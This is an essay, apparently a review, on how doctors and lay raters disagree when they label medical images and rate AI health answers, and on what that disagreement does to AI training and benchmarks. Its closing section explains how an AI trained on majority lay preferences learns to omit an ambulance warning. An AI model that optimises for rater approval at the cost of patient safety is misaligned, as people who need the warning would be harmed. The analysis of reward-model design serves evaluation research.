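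The two radiologists labelled consolidation in the reports almost identically, with a kappa of 0.94, but the kappa between the report labels and the image labels was only about 0.22. The radiologist who writes a report knows why the patient came in, and can use that to decide whether a white patch is likely to be an infection. Fytas and colleagues conclude that image labels are better for testing what an AI can detect in an X-ray, and report labels for testing whether it matches a doctor's interpretation in context. Labels can differ even within the same reports. In a second dataset, labels from the findings and impression sections had an average kappa of just 0.31.

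Software usually extracts the labels from radiology reports, adding its own errors. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists checked 120 labelled images from each of two widely used public datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either dataset. For lung cancer, agreement ranged from 15% to 40%. The sample contained 20 images for each of six labels, so it over-represents the rarer labels and doesn't give the error rate for the full datasets.

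The original reports mostly supported the radiologists. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 images, and the report agreed with the radiologist on 64 of them. In one case, the software had labelled an X-ray "pneumonia" although, according to the report, there was no definite sign of it. Rereading the reports could correct such errors, but better software would not settle the cases where the two radiologists disagreed with each other. They disagreed on about 20% of the images, usually because one accepted the label while the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the disease.

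*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from dermatology in which a single reference answer hides a possible cancer. Six dermatologists each ranked possible diagnoses for the same photograph. Five included melanoma, and four included haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Under the usual scoring, a diagnosis gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, with full points for ties. Haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33, so haemangioma becomes the reference answer. One AI's top three diagnoses were haemangioma and two kinds of mole, while another's were haemangioma, a mole and melanoma. Both are equally correct when scored against the single answer, even though only the second AI listed melanoma.

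Stutz and colleagues instead use a statistical model to generate many sets of probabilities for the possible diagnoses, all consistent with what the dermatologists wrote. They count how often an AI's list includes the most likely diagnosis. The AI that omitted melanoma included it in 52% or 70% of the sets, depending on the statistical model, while the other AI did so in at least 99%. How much the sets vary depends on how much the researchers choose to trust the dermatologists, so they recommend reporting results for a range of levels of trust.

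When they applied the method to a whole test set covering 419 skin conditions, at least a quarter of the images had a significantly uncertain top diagnosis. An AI's measured accuracy could differ by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable versions, enough to change which of two similar systems a developer chooses. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many images still had evidence for more than one risk level.

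Uncertain reference labels lower experts' scores too, as *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* argues, so an AI's low score on disputed images doesn't show that it reads them worse than a dermatologist would. A fair comparison requires scoring a dermatologist on the same images, against reference labels that exclude that dermatologist's own vote.

### Asking more people about harder cases

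Giving every image the same number of raters wastes effort on the easy ones. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with two raters and adding others one at a time until the combined answer is certain enough. If two raters are each right 80% of the time and agree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that they are right is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the threshold is 90%, the image needs no more raters. If they disagree, each answer has a 50% chance of being right, so a third rater sees the image.

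This approach achieved about the same accuracy as using a fixed number of raters, with up to 50% fewer answers. On a dataset of messages about the weather, it reached 88% accuracy with an average of six people per item instead of 12. Another dataset consisted of music clips. The only medical images were of brain tumours, and six AI models labelled them in place of experts, so the savings among doctors are unknown.

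The method could also stop collecting labels too early on a rare cancer. In the 20-image example, two nonexperts would agree that each of the four missed melanomas was a mole, and the expert would never see them. The method estimates each rater's accuracy from the pooled answers, so it could rank an expert who often disagrees with the group lower and ask that expert less often.

A developer could guard against this by requiring stronger evidence to settle on "mole" than on "melanoma". Suppose 20% of images show melanoma, and each rater finds 80% of melanomas and wrongly flags 10% of moles. After two "mole" answers, the chance of melanoma is still 1.2%. If a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms, that chance must fall below 0.2% before the developer settles on "mole", which takes four "mole" answers. This calculation assumes that raters make errors independently, so at least one of the four should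 be an expert with different training.

Sending a specialist only the cases with split votes would miss shared mistakes too, so the developer would also need to send a random sample of unanimous cases. If the specialist finds melanoma in 2 of 200 images that everybody called moles, a set of 10,000 such images probably contains about 100 more, although the number could easily be several times smaller or larger. Such a result would justify retraining the raters or checking more images.

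Krause and colleagues trained their AI on more than 1.6 million eye photographs with ordinary grades, and chose its settings using 3,737 photographs whose grades specialists had settled by discussion. The ordinary grades came from a screening service's graders and from a set of ophthalmologists and senior trainees, and the AI learned to predict each group's grade separately. A developer could do the same with experts and nonexperts, so that many nonexpert labels help the AI learn what the images look like without outweighing the experts' labels.

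### Training on the spread of opinion

A developer can also train an AI on the share of raters who chose each answer, known as soft labels. The AI then pays a penalty for each image of

penalty = −Σ (share of raters choosing *k*) × ln(AI's probability for *k*)

where Σ means adding up over the possible answers. Suppose one rater in four says "melanoma". An AI that gives melanoma a 25% chance has a penalty of 0.56, and one that gives it a 1% chance has a penalty of 1.16. With a majority label of "mole", the penalties would be 0.29 and 0.01, so training would push the AI towards near certainty that the lesion is harmless.

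*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested soft labels on a language task in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Soft labels barely changed how often the AI chose the most popular answer (77.8%, against 76.9% with majority labels). But they made it much better at recognising which items people disagreed about, raising the correlation between its uncertainty and their disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64. Adding the same amount of doubt to every label did not have this effect, because it didn't show the AI which items were disputed.

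Labels from about ten people per item achieved most of the improvement in matching the overall spread of answers, but recognising the disputed items took 20 to 50 people. These numbers could be quite different for medical images. At £17 per reading, 20 dermatologists would cost £340 per image. A nonexpert crowd would be far cheaper, but it may disagree about different images than dermatologists do.

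Some evidence suggests that disagreement among people who label skin images contains medical information. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) found that how closely people agreed on a lesion's outline was associated with whether the lesion was malignant. Training AI models to predict this agreement alongside the diagnosis improved their balanced accuracy by 4.2% on average.

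Soft labels keep a lone expert's view, but its share of the label shrinks as the number of raters grows. If only the expert chooses melanoma, its share is 25% among four raters and 2% among 50. Neither figure is the probability of cancer, so a developer who wants the AI to output a probability of disease would have to weight the raters and recalibrate the result against known diagnoses.

### When to keep a disagreement and when to resolve it

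The best argument for resolving disagreements is that many come from mistakes, such as taking dust on a lens for a sign of eye disease or assigning a pneumonia label when the report rules pneumonia out. An AI trained to reproduce the range of opinions on such images learns to be unsure about things that someone could have checked. Resolving disagreements matters even more for testing than for training, because a modest number of wrong test labels can hide a real improvement in the AI.

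But discussion can't add information that the image lacks. When two dermatologists informally reviewed some of the most disputed cases for Stutz and colleagues, they attributed most of the disagreements to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a few to labellers' mistakes. If they were right, forcing a consensus on those cases would give the AI a confident answer that no dermatologist could justify. Another photograph, a biopsy or a follow-up visit could settle some of them, but until then "uncertain, possible melanoma" is a more accurate label than a single diagnosis.

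Keeping the original labels takes little extra work and leaves both options open. *VGGSounder* could use known answers to estimate each person's errors only because its developers had recorded who gave which answer. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), the researchers wanted to compare AI models with individual dermatologists on 318 public cases, each of which three dermatologists had found clear enough to diagnose. But the public files did not cleanly separate the three opinions, and the researchers could reconstruct them for only 78 cases. Those 78 had more possible diagnoses than the rest, and the dermatologists were less confident about them, so the comparison covers an unusually difficult quarter of the set.

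## How far doctors agree when they rate AI medical answers

Doctors can check some parts of an AI's written advice, such as a drug dose, against a reference book, but no medical test can show whether a chatbot gave the best reply to someone who mentions suicide.

Developers still train and test AI systems on doctors' ratings of such replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, for example by writing ideal responses or rating the safety of the model's responses. When clinicians judged whether a response was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. How much better this is than chance depends on the share of responses they called desirable. If each clinician called 80% of them desirable, two clinicians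 would agree 68% of the time by chance, only three percentage points below the low end of that range.

### How a split rating becomes a training signal

The reward model that guides an AI's training learns to predict people's ratings. If it is trained to minimise squared error, it learns the average rating when raters disagree. Suppose three psychiatrists score two replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The first reply gets 5, 5 and 1, with the 1 coming from a psychiatrist who thinks it is dangerous. The second gets 4, 4 and 3. Both average 3.67, so the reward model learns to give them the same score.

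Comparisons between replies lose the minority view in a different way. If 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, a standard reward model scores A slightly higher. An AI trained only to maximise that score would then choose A every time, rather than 60% of the time.

A few experts can strongly influence the result. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist task. Yet researchers often don't report whether their experts agreed. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, looked at 14 studies in which experts rated answers to medical questions, and only four reported a measure of agreement.

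### HealthBench: doctors who are similarly strict but often disagree

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test how well AI systems handle realistic health conversations. It scores their answers against criteria written by physicians, 262 of whom took part in the project. To find out how consistently doctors apply such criteria, OpenAI also had physicians mark, yes or no, whether an answer met a given criterion. The 34 criteria used for this covered areas such as referring people to emergency care, asking for missing information and expressing uncertainty.

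In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case paired one answer with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Differences in how strict physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the yes-or-no labels. Physicians said "yes" 77% of the time on average, and the 2.4% implies that about two-thirds of them would be within seven percentage points of that rate if they judged the same cases. Differences between the criteria accounted for another 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

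That 81.8% includes both disagreement between doctors and real differences between answers that both doctors noticed, such as one answer recommending an ambulance and another failing to. By a rough calculation, disagreement makes up about 62% of the total variance. Pairs of labels differ on 22.5% of cases, so the variance within cases is half of 0.225, or about 0.113, out of a total of 0.181. Only about 4% of the disagreement comes from some doctors being stricter overall.

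Borgohain and Mariathas looked for features that predict which cases divide doctors, with little success. Medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the length of the answer explained almost none of the disagreement. They found the clearest signal in 8,526 cases for which other physicians had already judged whether the patient's question left room for uncertainty, and of what kind.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which doctors disagreed |
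|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Medical ambiguity, where medicine has no settled answer, had no detectable effect, though the data are compatible with an increase in the odds of up to 25%. Perhaps doctors can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty when the evidence is unsettled, but imagine different patients when a question is vague. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

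The data can't show much about why the rest of the disagreements occurred. Because 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physician graders, nearly every disagreement is a tie, with no way to tell which physician is the outlier. No physician graded the same case twice, so a difference in medical outlook looks the same as a hasty click. Hasty or unstable judgments could be common. In a breast biopsy study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who saw the same atypical sample twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

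### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues found large and consistent differences in how three psychiatrists rated AI replies. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, and collected replies from four AI models. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scale and practising on examples. Each then scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written them.

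The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. A value below 0.40 is usually considered poor. The table shows the intraclass correlation for a single rater, along with each psychiatrist's average score.

| Quality | Reliability | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
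|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (stating the AI's limits) | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

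The psychiatrists disagreed most on topics where a bad reply could do the most harm. Their scores differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicide, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They disagreed as much about replies to people with hallucinations as about those on suicide, but less about all other topics. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

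Interviews after the ratings suggested that each psychiatrist had a coherent outlook. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and generally passed a reply that avoided harm even if it missed a chance to help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and might fail a safe reply if it was so cold that the user would close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which the AI can't see, and so wanted replies to state the AI's limits explicitly.

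The scores for boundaries show how these outlooks led to different ratings. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a high score only if the AI reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, which few replies did. As a result, C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 that A had given a 4.

The rating scale may have caused part of this disagreement. For boundaries, it assigns a 4 to a reply that has a "clear role statement" and recommends professional care, and a 2 to one that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that recommends a doctor and avoids diagnosis but never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so A and C had to decide for themselves which part of the definition mattered more.

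On the researchers' scale, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", so C's harm scores of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C saw less harm in the replies than the other two raters did. C also found the replies less adequate as support than they did, which is compatible with seeing less harm. The researchers instead treat high harm scores as signs of greater harm and describe C as the rater who saw the most danger.

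The interviews are weaker evidence than the scores. The researchers used them to look for explanations of disagreements they had already found, and people can give good reasons afterwards for choices they made quickly. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how much of the variation came from individual raters being inconsistent.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

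The two groups had similar amounts of disagreement overall, although the HealthBench physicians seem interchangeable and the psychiatrists seem to hold different standards. Two doctors who each say "yes" 77% of the time would disagree on 35.4% of cases by chance (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The HealthBench physicians disagreed on 22.5%, so their agreement beyond chance was about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The psychiatrists' reliability across all eight qualities was 0.27.

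The 2.4% is the share of variance that comes from the raters' general strictness, which should be low, while the 0.27 is the share that comes from the answers, which should be high. Borgohain and Mariathas compare their 2.4% with a value of 0.43 from another study of clinicians' ratings, but that 0.43 measures agreement and should be compared with the 0.36.

The two studies differ in where the disagreement came from, partly because they had different numbers of raters. In a panel of three, one unusual rater has a large effect. On boundaries, psychiatrists A and B differed by 0.28 points on average, while C was at least 1.4 points below both. HealthBench had 186 physicians, and removing the votes of the seven whose grading was most unusual lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A panel of three psychiatrists can show that such differences exist, but it is too small to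 show how common they are.

The form of the question probably also affects how far doctors agree. A psychiatrist who scores boundaries from 1 to 5 has to decide what good boundaries are and then how far the reply falls short. With a yes-or-no criterion, much of the first decision is already made. If the criterion is "tells the user that it is an AI", A and C would probably give the same answer, even though they disagree about whether it matters. Their disagreement about standards would then come up when someone writes the criteria, not in the ratings.

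General strictness is also a poor measure of a doctor's outlook. A doctor who is demanding about emergency referrals and relaxed about tone could have the same overall pass rate as a colleague with the opposite priorities. When Borgohain and Mariathas accounted for physicians applying particular criteria differently, the share of variance due to the criteria alone fell by half. This suggests that about 8% of the variance came from doctors being strict about different things, over three times as much as from general strictness. The HealthBench physicians may therefore differ in similar ways to A and C.

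The subject of the answers is a weaker explanation for the disagreement. Other clinicians have rated chatbots' replies to suicidal users consistently, even though mental health is hard to judge. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians assessed 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians per conversation. They used a form with 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it gave a crisis line. Their answers determined a safety rating on each of five aspects. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists.

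The form alone doesn't explain this agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may have shared a view of good practice. They had trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The conversations may also have varied more in quality than the replies the psychiatrists saw, which would make good and bad ones easier to tell apart.

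### Where doctors agree more

Agreement is higher when doctors judge short factual answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues had ten physicians mark AI answers to 200 questions from flashcards that German medical students use for revision. The physicians could see a reference answer, but they had no joint training and did not discuss the answers. They gave the same verdict as a colleague 84.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61.

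The same ten physicians agreed far less about whether each question was easy, medium or hard (alpha of 0.21) than about whether answers were correct. So doctors who largely agree on correctness can still disagree on a judgment that has no reference answer and depends on their own experience. The measured agreement on correctness is also slightly inflated, because physicians could decline to judge an answer and the researchers left those cases out. On the hardest questions, the typical physician declined about 14% of the time.

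*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to HealthBench because doctors check long answers against written criteria. Each of its Chinese medical cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria, most of which apply to only a few cases. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, judged the same answers from 11 AI models, producing 82,500 pairs of decisions. The paper measures agreement with macro-F1, which averages the agreement on met and unmet criteria and is about 0.5 here for random yes-or-no decisions. Agreement averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across the AI models. HealthBench physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 on the same measure across topics.

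This comparison used records from two groups that each included people who checked the annotators' work, so individual doctors might agree less. The groups disagreed most about answers that were broadly sensible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, which medicines to avoid or when to return for follow-up. One doctor may give credit for an implied warning that another marks as missing.

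The next table puts the studies on a common scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences mean little because each study used a slightly different statistic and the figures marked "about" are conversions from the published results.

| Study | What doctors judged | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities of mental health replies, scored 1 to 5 | 0.15 |
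| Philipp and colleagues | How difficult a question is | 0.21 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas (HealthBench) | Whether an answer meets a general criterion | about 0.36 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion, mostly case-specific | about 0.54 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short answer is correct | 0.61 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Safety in conversations about suicide, using 30 defined items | 0.77 |

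Doctors generally agree more when someone has already defined what a good answer contains. But these studies also differ in their raters, training and AI models, so the table can't prove that better definitions caused the higher agreement.

### Would clearer questions help?

Bologna and colleagues tested the effect of question design more directly. Six physicians rated answers, some written by doctors and some by AI, to 100 questions from real patients. They rated the answers either as a whole or one sentence at a time, with detailed instructions for both.

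Rating single sentences instead of whole answers raised agreement on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence that looks irrelevant alone can make sense as part of the whole answer. These figures run high when nearly every answer gets the same rating, as happened with correctness, so the table above omits them, but they are still useful for comparing the two methods.

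Neither method produced reliable ratings of whether an answer warned the patient about risks. Agreement was 0.24 for whole answers and 0.27 or 0.43 for sentences, depending on how the researchers scored them. To notice a missing warning, a doctor has to think of what the answer should have said, and highlighting a sentence doesn't help. The researchers suggest giving raters a checklist of risks, similar to what Bentley and colleagues did. Trying a checklist on other kinds of medical advice would be a sensible next experiment.

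Filling in missing context could also reduce disagreement. In the HealthBench cases with uncertainty labels, doctors disagreed on about 19% overall. If better information brought the cases with missing context down to the same rate as the rest, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, a drop of nearly a third. But removing all the vague questions would make the test less realistic, even if the ratings became more consistent, because real patients often ask vague questions and a good AI should notice what it needs to know. It would be better to keep the patient's question as it is and tell the raters what the AI ought to have asked.

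### Does averaging erase differences of principle?

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the psychiatrists' scores produces a standard that none of them holds. On boundaries, the mean of the three psychiatrists' average scores is 3.16, which is too strict for psychiatrist A and too lenient for psychiatrist C. The researchers doubt that discussion would solve the problem, because it assumes there is a correct answer to find. One psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care, and the final scores might reflect who was more persuasive.

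This objection is strong when raters agree about what a reply contains but disagree about whether that is good enough. The boundaries scores seem to fit this description, at least in part. The objection doesn't apply when several people estimate the chance that a cell is cancerous. Their errors scatter around a true answer, so the average may be closer to the truth even if it matches nobody's estimate. The low correctness scores are more ambiguous, since better information or more careful reading might settle many of those disputes.

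More raters would make the average more stable. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* similar raters is

reliability of the average = *kr*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

The psychiatrists' overall reliability of 0.27 rises to 0.53 when the ratings of three psychiatrists are averaged. Reaching 0.75, which usually counts as excellent, would take nine psychiatrists overall and 32 for boundaries. Some published figures look high because they describe an average of several experts. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.94 for the average of five experts. By the same formula, a single expert's reliability would be between about 0.37 and 0.76.

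Even a stable average depends on who the raters are. The average for boundaries would be 3.26 with two raters like A and one like C, but 2.69 with one like A and two like C. Adding hundreds of raters in either proportion would make the average more precise without showing which proportion is right. The developer sets this proportion when recruiting raters, even if unintentionally.

The method of combining experts' opinions can also change how good an AI appears. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI systems that grade medical answers, describes one that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. It would be unfair to count verdicts that matched only a minority of experts as errors if those experts had good reasons.

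Clearer questions and larger panels partly answer the objection because they reduce careless errors and separate questions of fact from questions of standards, but someone still has to set the standards. To rate boundaries, a developer could ask raters whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help when needed, each as a yes-or-no question. Whether every reply must say it comes from an AI is then a policy that the developer can state openly and that patients, as well as doctors, can help set.

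When a quality can't be defined this way, Jafari and colleagues recommend that raters describe their clinical outlook before they start, and that developers keep the scores separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits people in immediate danger. This is harder for a general chatbot, because the next user could be in crisis or just curious. A developer could first have the same doctors rate some replies again a few weeks later. If C still gives a 2 where A gives a 4, the difference reflects stable standards and is worth recording. If both change their scores, much of the difference was noise, and averaging is the right remedy.

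Even a reliable panel can give a dangerous reply opposite safety ratings. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the three clinicians agreed unanimously on 336 of 450 safety ratings. The most common disagreement, in about 31 of the 450, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. One reason is that a reply was rated "high potential for harm" if it failed a single item, such as giving a valid crisis line. A majority vote would hide some of these warnings. Since the form shows which item each clinician marked, a developer could instead send every reply that only one clinician rated "high potential for harm" to another clinician, who would only need to check the marked item, such as whether the reply gave a valid crisis line.

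## What lay people can judge in AI medical answers

Lay people can report whether they understood an answer, whether it was useful and respectful, and what they would do after reading it. Accuracy, omissions and urgency are harder for them to judge, because they would need to know what a correct answer contains. Studies in which both lay people and doctors rated AI answers mostly fit this division, though most are small. Lay people can check for some omissions if they are told what to look for. Once clinicians have decided that every reply to a suicidal user should include a valid crisis line, someone with no medical training can check whether a reply has one, even if they might never have noticed the omission on their own.

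### When lay people and doctors rate the same answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three AI models each answer the same 30 questions from an online forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
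|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The lay people ranked the models differently depending on what they were asked to judge. They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although the physicians rated them the least accurate. But when asked whether an answer gave clear steps they could take, they ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did. Their trust ratings differed by only 0.15 points between the top and bottom models, compared with 0.54 points for the physicians' accuracy ratings.

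The researchers also compared the ratings of individual answers from the same model. For ChatGPT, ease of understanding fell as the physicians' scores for accuracy and completeness rose (correlations of −0.37 and −0.38), perhaps because fuller answers contain more detail. For Gemini, lay people's trust rose with accuracy (correlation of 0.47), but the two were almost unrelated for the other two models.

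These correlations are weak evidence because each is based on only 30 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.37 runs from about −0.64 to −0.01. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 correlations of this kind. Eight were statistically significant, and about two would be expected to be significant by chance alone. None would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The ten lay people were all students or graduates, with an average age of about 25, so they may have found medical prose easier than many patients would.

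Specialists and patients disagreed about accuracy in a study of inflammatory bowel disease. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three specialists and three patients compare 263 pairs of answers, one from a handbook written mainly by doctors and one from GPT-3.5. Both groups rated the AI's answers as more complete, but the specialists found the handbook more accurate and the patients found the AI more accurate. These differences cancelled out in the combined averages, which were 4.11 for the handbook and 4.12 for the AI, so a developer who saw only those averages would have missed the specialists' concern.

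Other comparisons support the same conclusion but have serious weaknesses. In Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management*, doctors rated two versions of ChatGPT above two AI search tools, while 120 relatives of child patients rated all four about equally. However, the relatives read shorter answers. The researchers had also removed 11 answers they considered unsafe or misleading and scored them as zero. Four of these came from ChatGPT-3.5, more than from any other system, so the zeros could have hidden a preference for it. Removing the unsafe answers also prevented the study from testing whether relatives would notice the danger.

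The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which experts and nonexperts graded 94 ChatGPT answers and agreed on only 34%. Both groups called 31% correct, so they both rejected only about 3%. A developer who discarded only the answers both groups rejected would have kept almost every answer that worried the experts.

### Trust in inaccurate advice

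Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay people notice inaccurate medical advice in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in NEJM AI as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers then selected 30 answers of each kind, along with 30 written by doctors.

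In one experiment, 96 people each read ten of these answers without knowing who had written them, and imagined that they were the patient. The scores below are on a scale from 1 to 5, except those in the first row.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trusted it | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
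| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical care afterwards | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Lay readers trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. Individual readers rated only 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers "not valid", compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones. If we treat that rating as a flag for low accuracy, a majority vote of three independent readers would flag fewer than 5% of the low-accuracy answers. Acting on any single flag from nine independent readers would catch about 71% of them, but would also flag 37% of the high-accuracy answers.

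Some of this trust may have been justified, because "low accuracy" did not necessarily mean wrong. An answer fell into that group if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to judge the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the two.

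The source also influenced lay readers. In another experiment, they trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them. Developers should therefore hide the source of answers from both expert and lay raters.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but doctors still find omissions in well-written answers. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, asked 21 people with type 2 diabetes what they had used AI for, and collected 784 questions. Seven physicians, five of them in endocrinology, scored four AI systems' answers to 66 of them. One physician recalled an answer that described the side effects of metformin, a common diabetes drug, but played down the need to stop taking it before a scan with contrast dye. Another criticised an answer about low blood sugar for leaving out when to eat sugar and when to call for help.

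Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" to describe how polished language can make advice seem more authoritative than its content justifies. The patients in their study never rated the answers the physicians scored, so the study doesn't show how often the illusion misleads patients. But the physicians' scores show that direct advice can be poor. Of the four systems, ERNIE Bot scored highest for practical suggestions, with 17.1 out of 20 against ChatGPT's 16.5. Its total, however, was 88 out of 120 against ChatGPT's 103. Physicians found that its instructions sometimes left out warnings for people with damaged eyes or nerves. "Clear steps to take" matched the physicians' ranking in the study by Afolabi and colleagues, but developers can't rely on it to do so in general.

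### How a lay majority can reward a missing warning

Suppose someone who takes insulin feels shaky and sweaty and asks an AI what to do. Answer A gives a short, kind explanation of low blood sugar and suggests a sugary drink and some rest. Answer B gives the same advice, but also says to check again after 15 minutes and to call an ambulance if the person passes out, can't swallow safely or doesn't recover. Suppose also that seven out of ten lay raters prefer A because it is shorter and less frightening.

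A standard reward model learns from such comparisons by giving each answer a score such that

chance that a rater prefers A = 1/(1 + e^(−(*score of A* − *score of B*)))

If 70% of raters prefer A, its score will be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An AI trained to get high scores then learns to leave out the ambulance warning.

Recruiting more lay raters doesn't solve the problem, because it only makes a majority for A more certain. If lay raters prefer A by seven votes to three, adding three doctors who all prefer B still leaves A ahead by seven to six.

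Suppose 1,000 people receive the answer, and five of them get worse and would call an ambulance in time only if they had read B. If the 1,000 split as the raters did, 700 would prefer A and 300 would prefer B, so choosing A gives 400 more people the answer they prefer. That makes sense only if a dangerous delay is less than 80 times as bad as getting the answer they like less. The vote doesn't account for this difference in severity, because it counts a preference for a gentler tone as much as a preference for the warning that could save a life.

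A developer could instead have doctors decide which warnings an answer must contain, and reject any answer that lacks one, however many people like it. Lay raters would then pick the version of B with the clearest warning from several. They might also be able to check for the warning themselves once a doctor has specified it, though the developer should first compare their checks with doctors' on a sample of answers.

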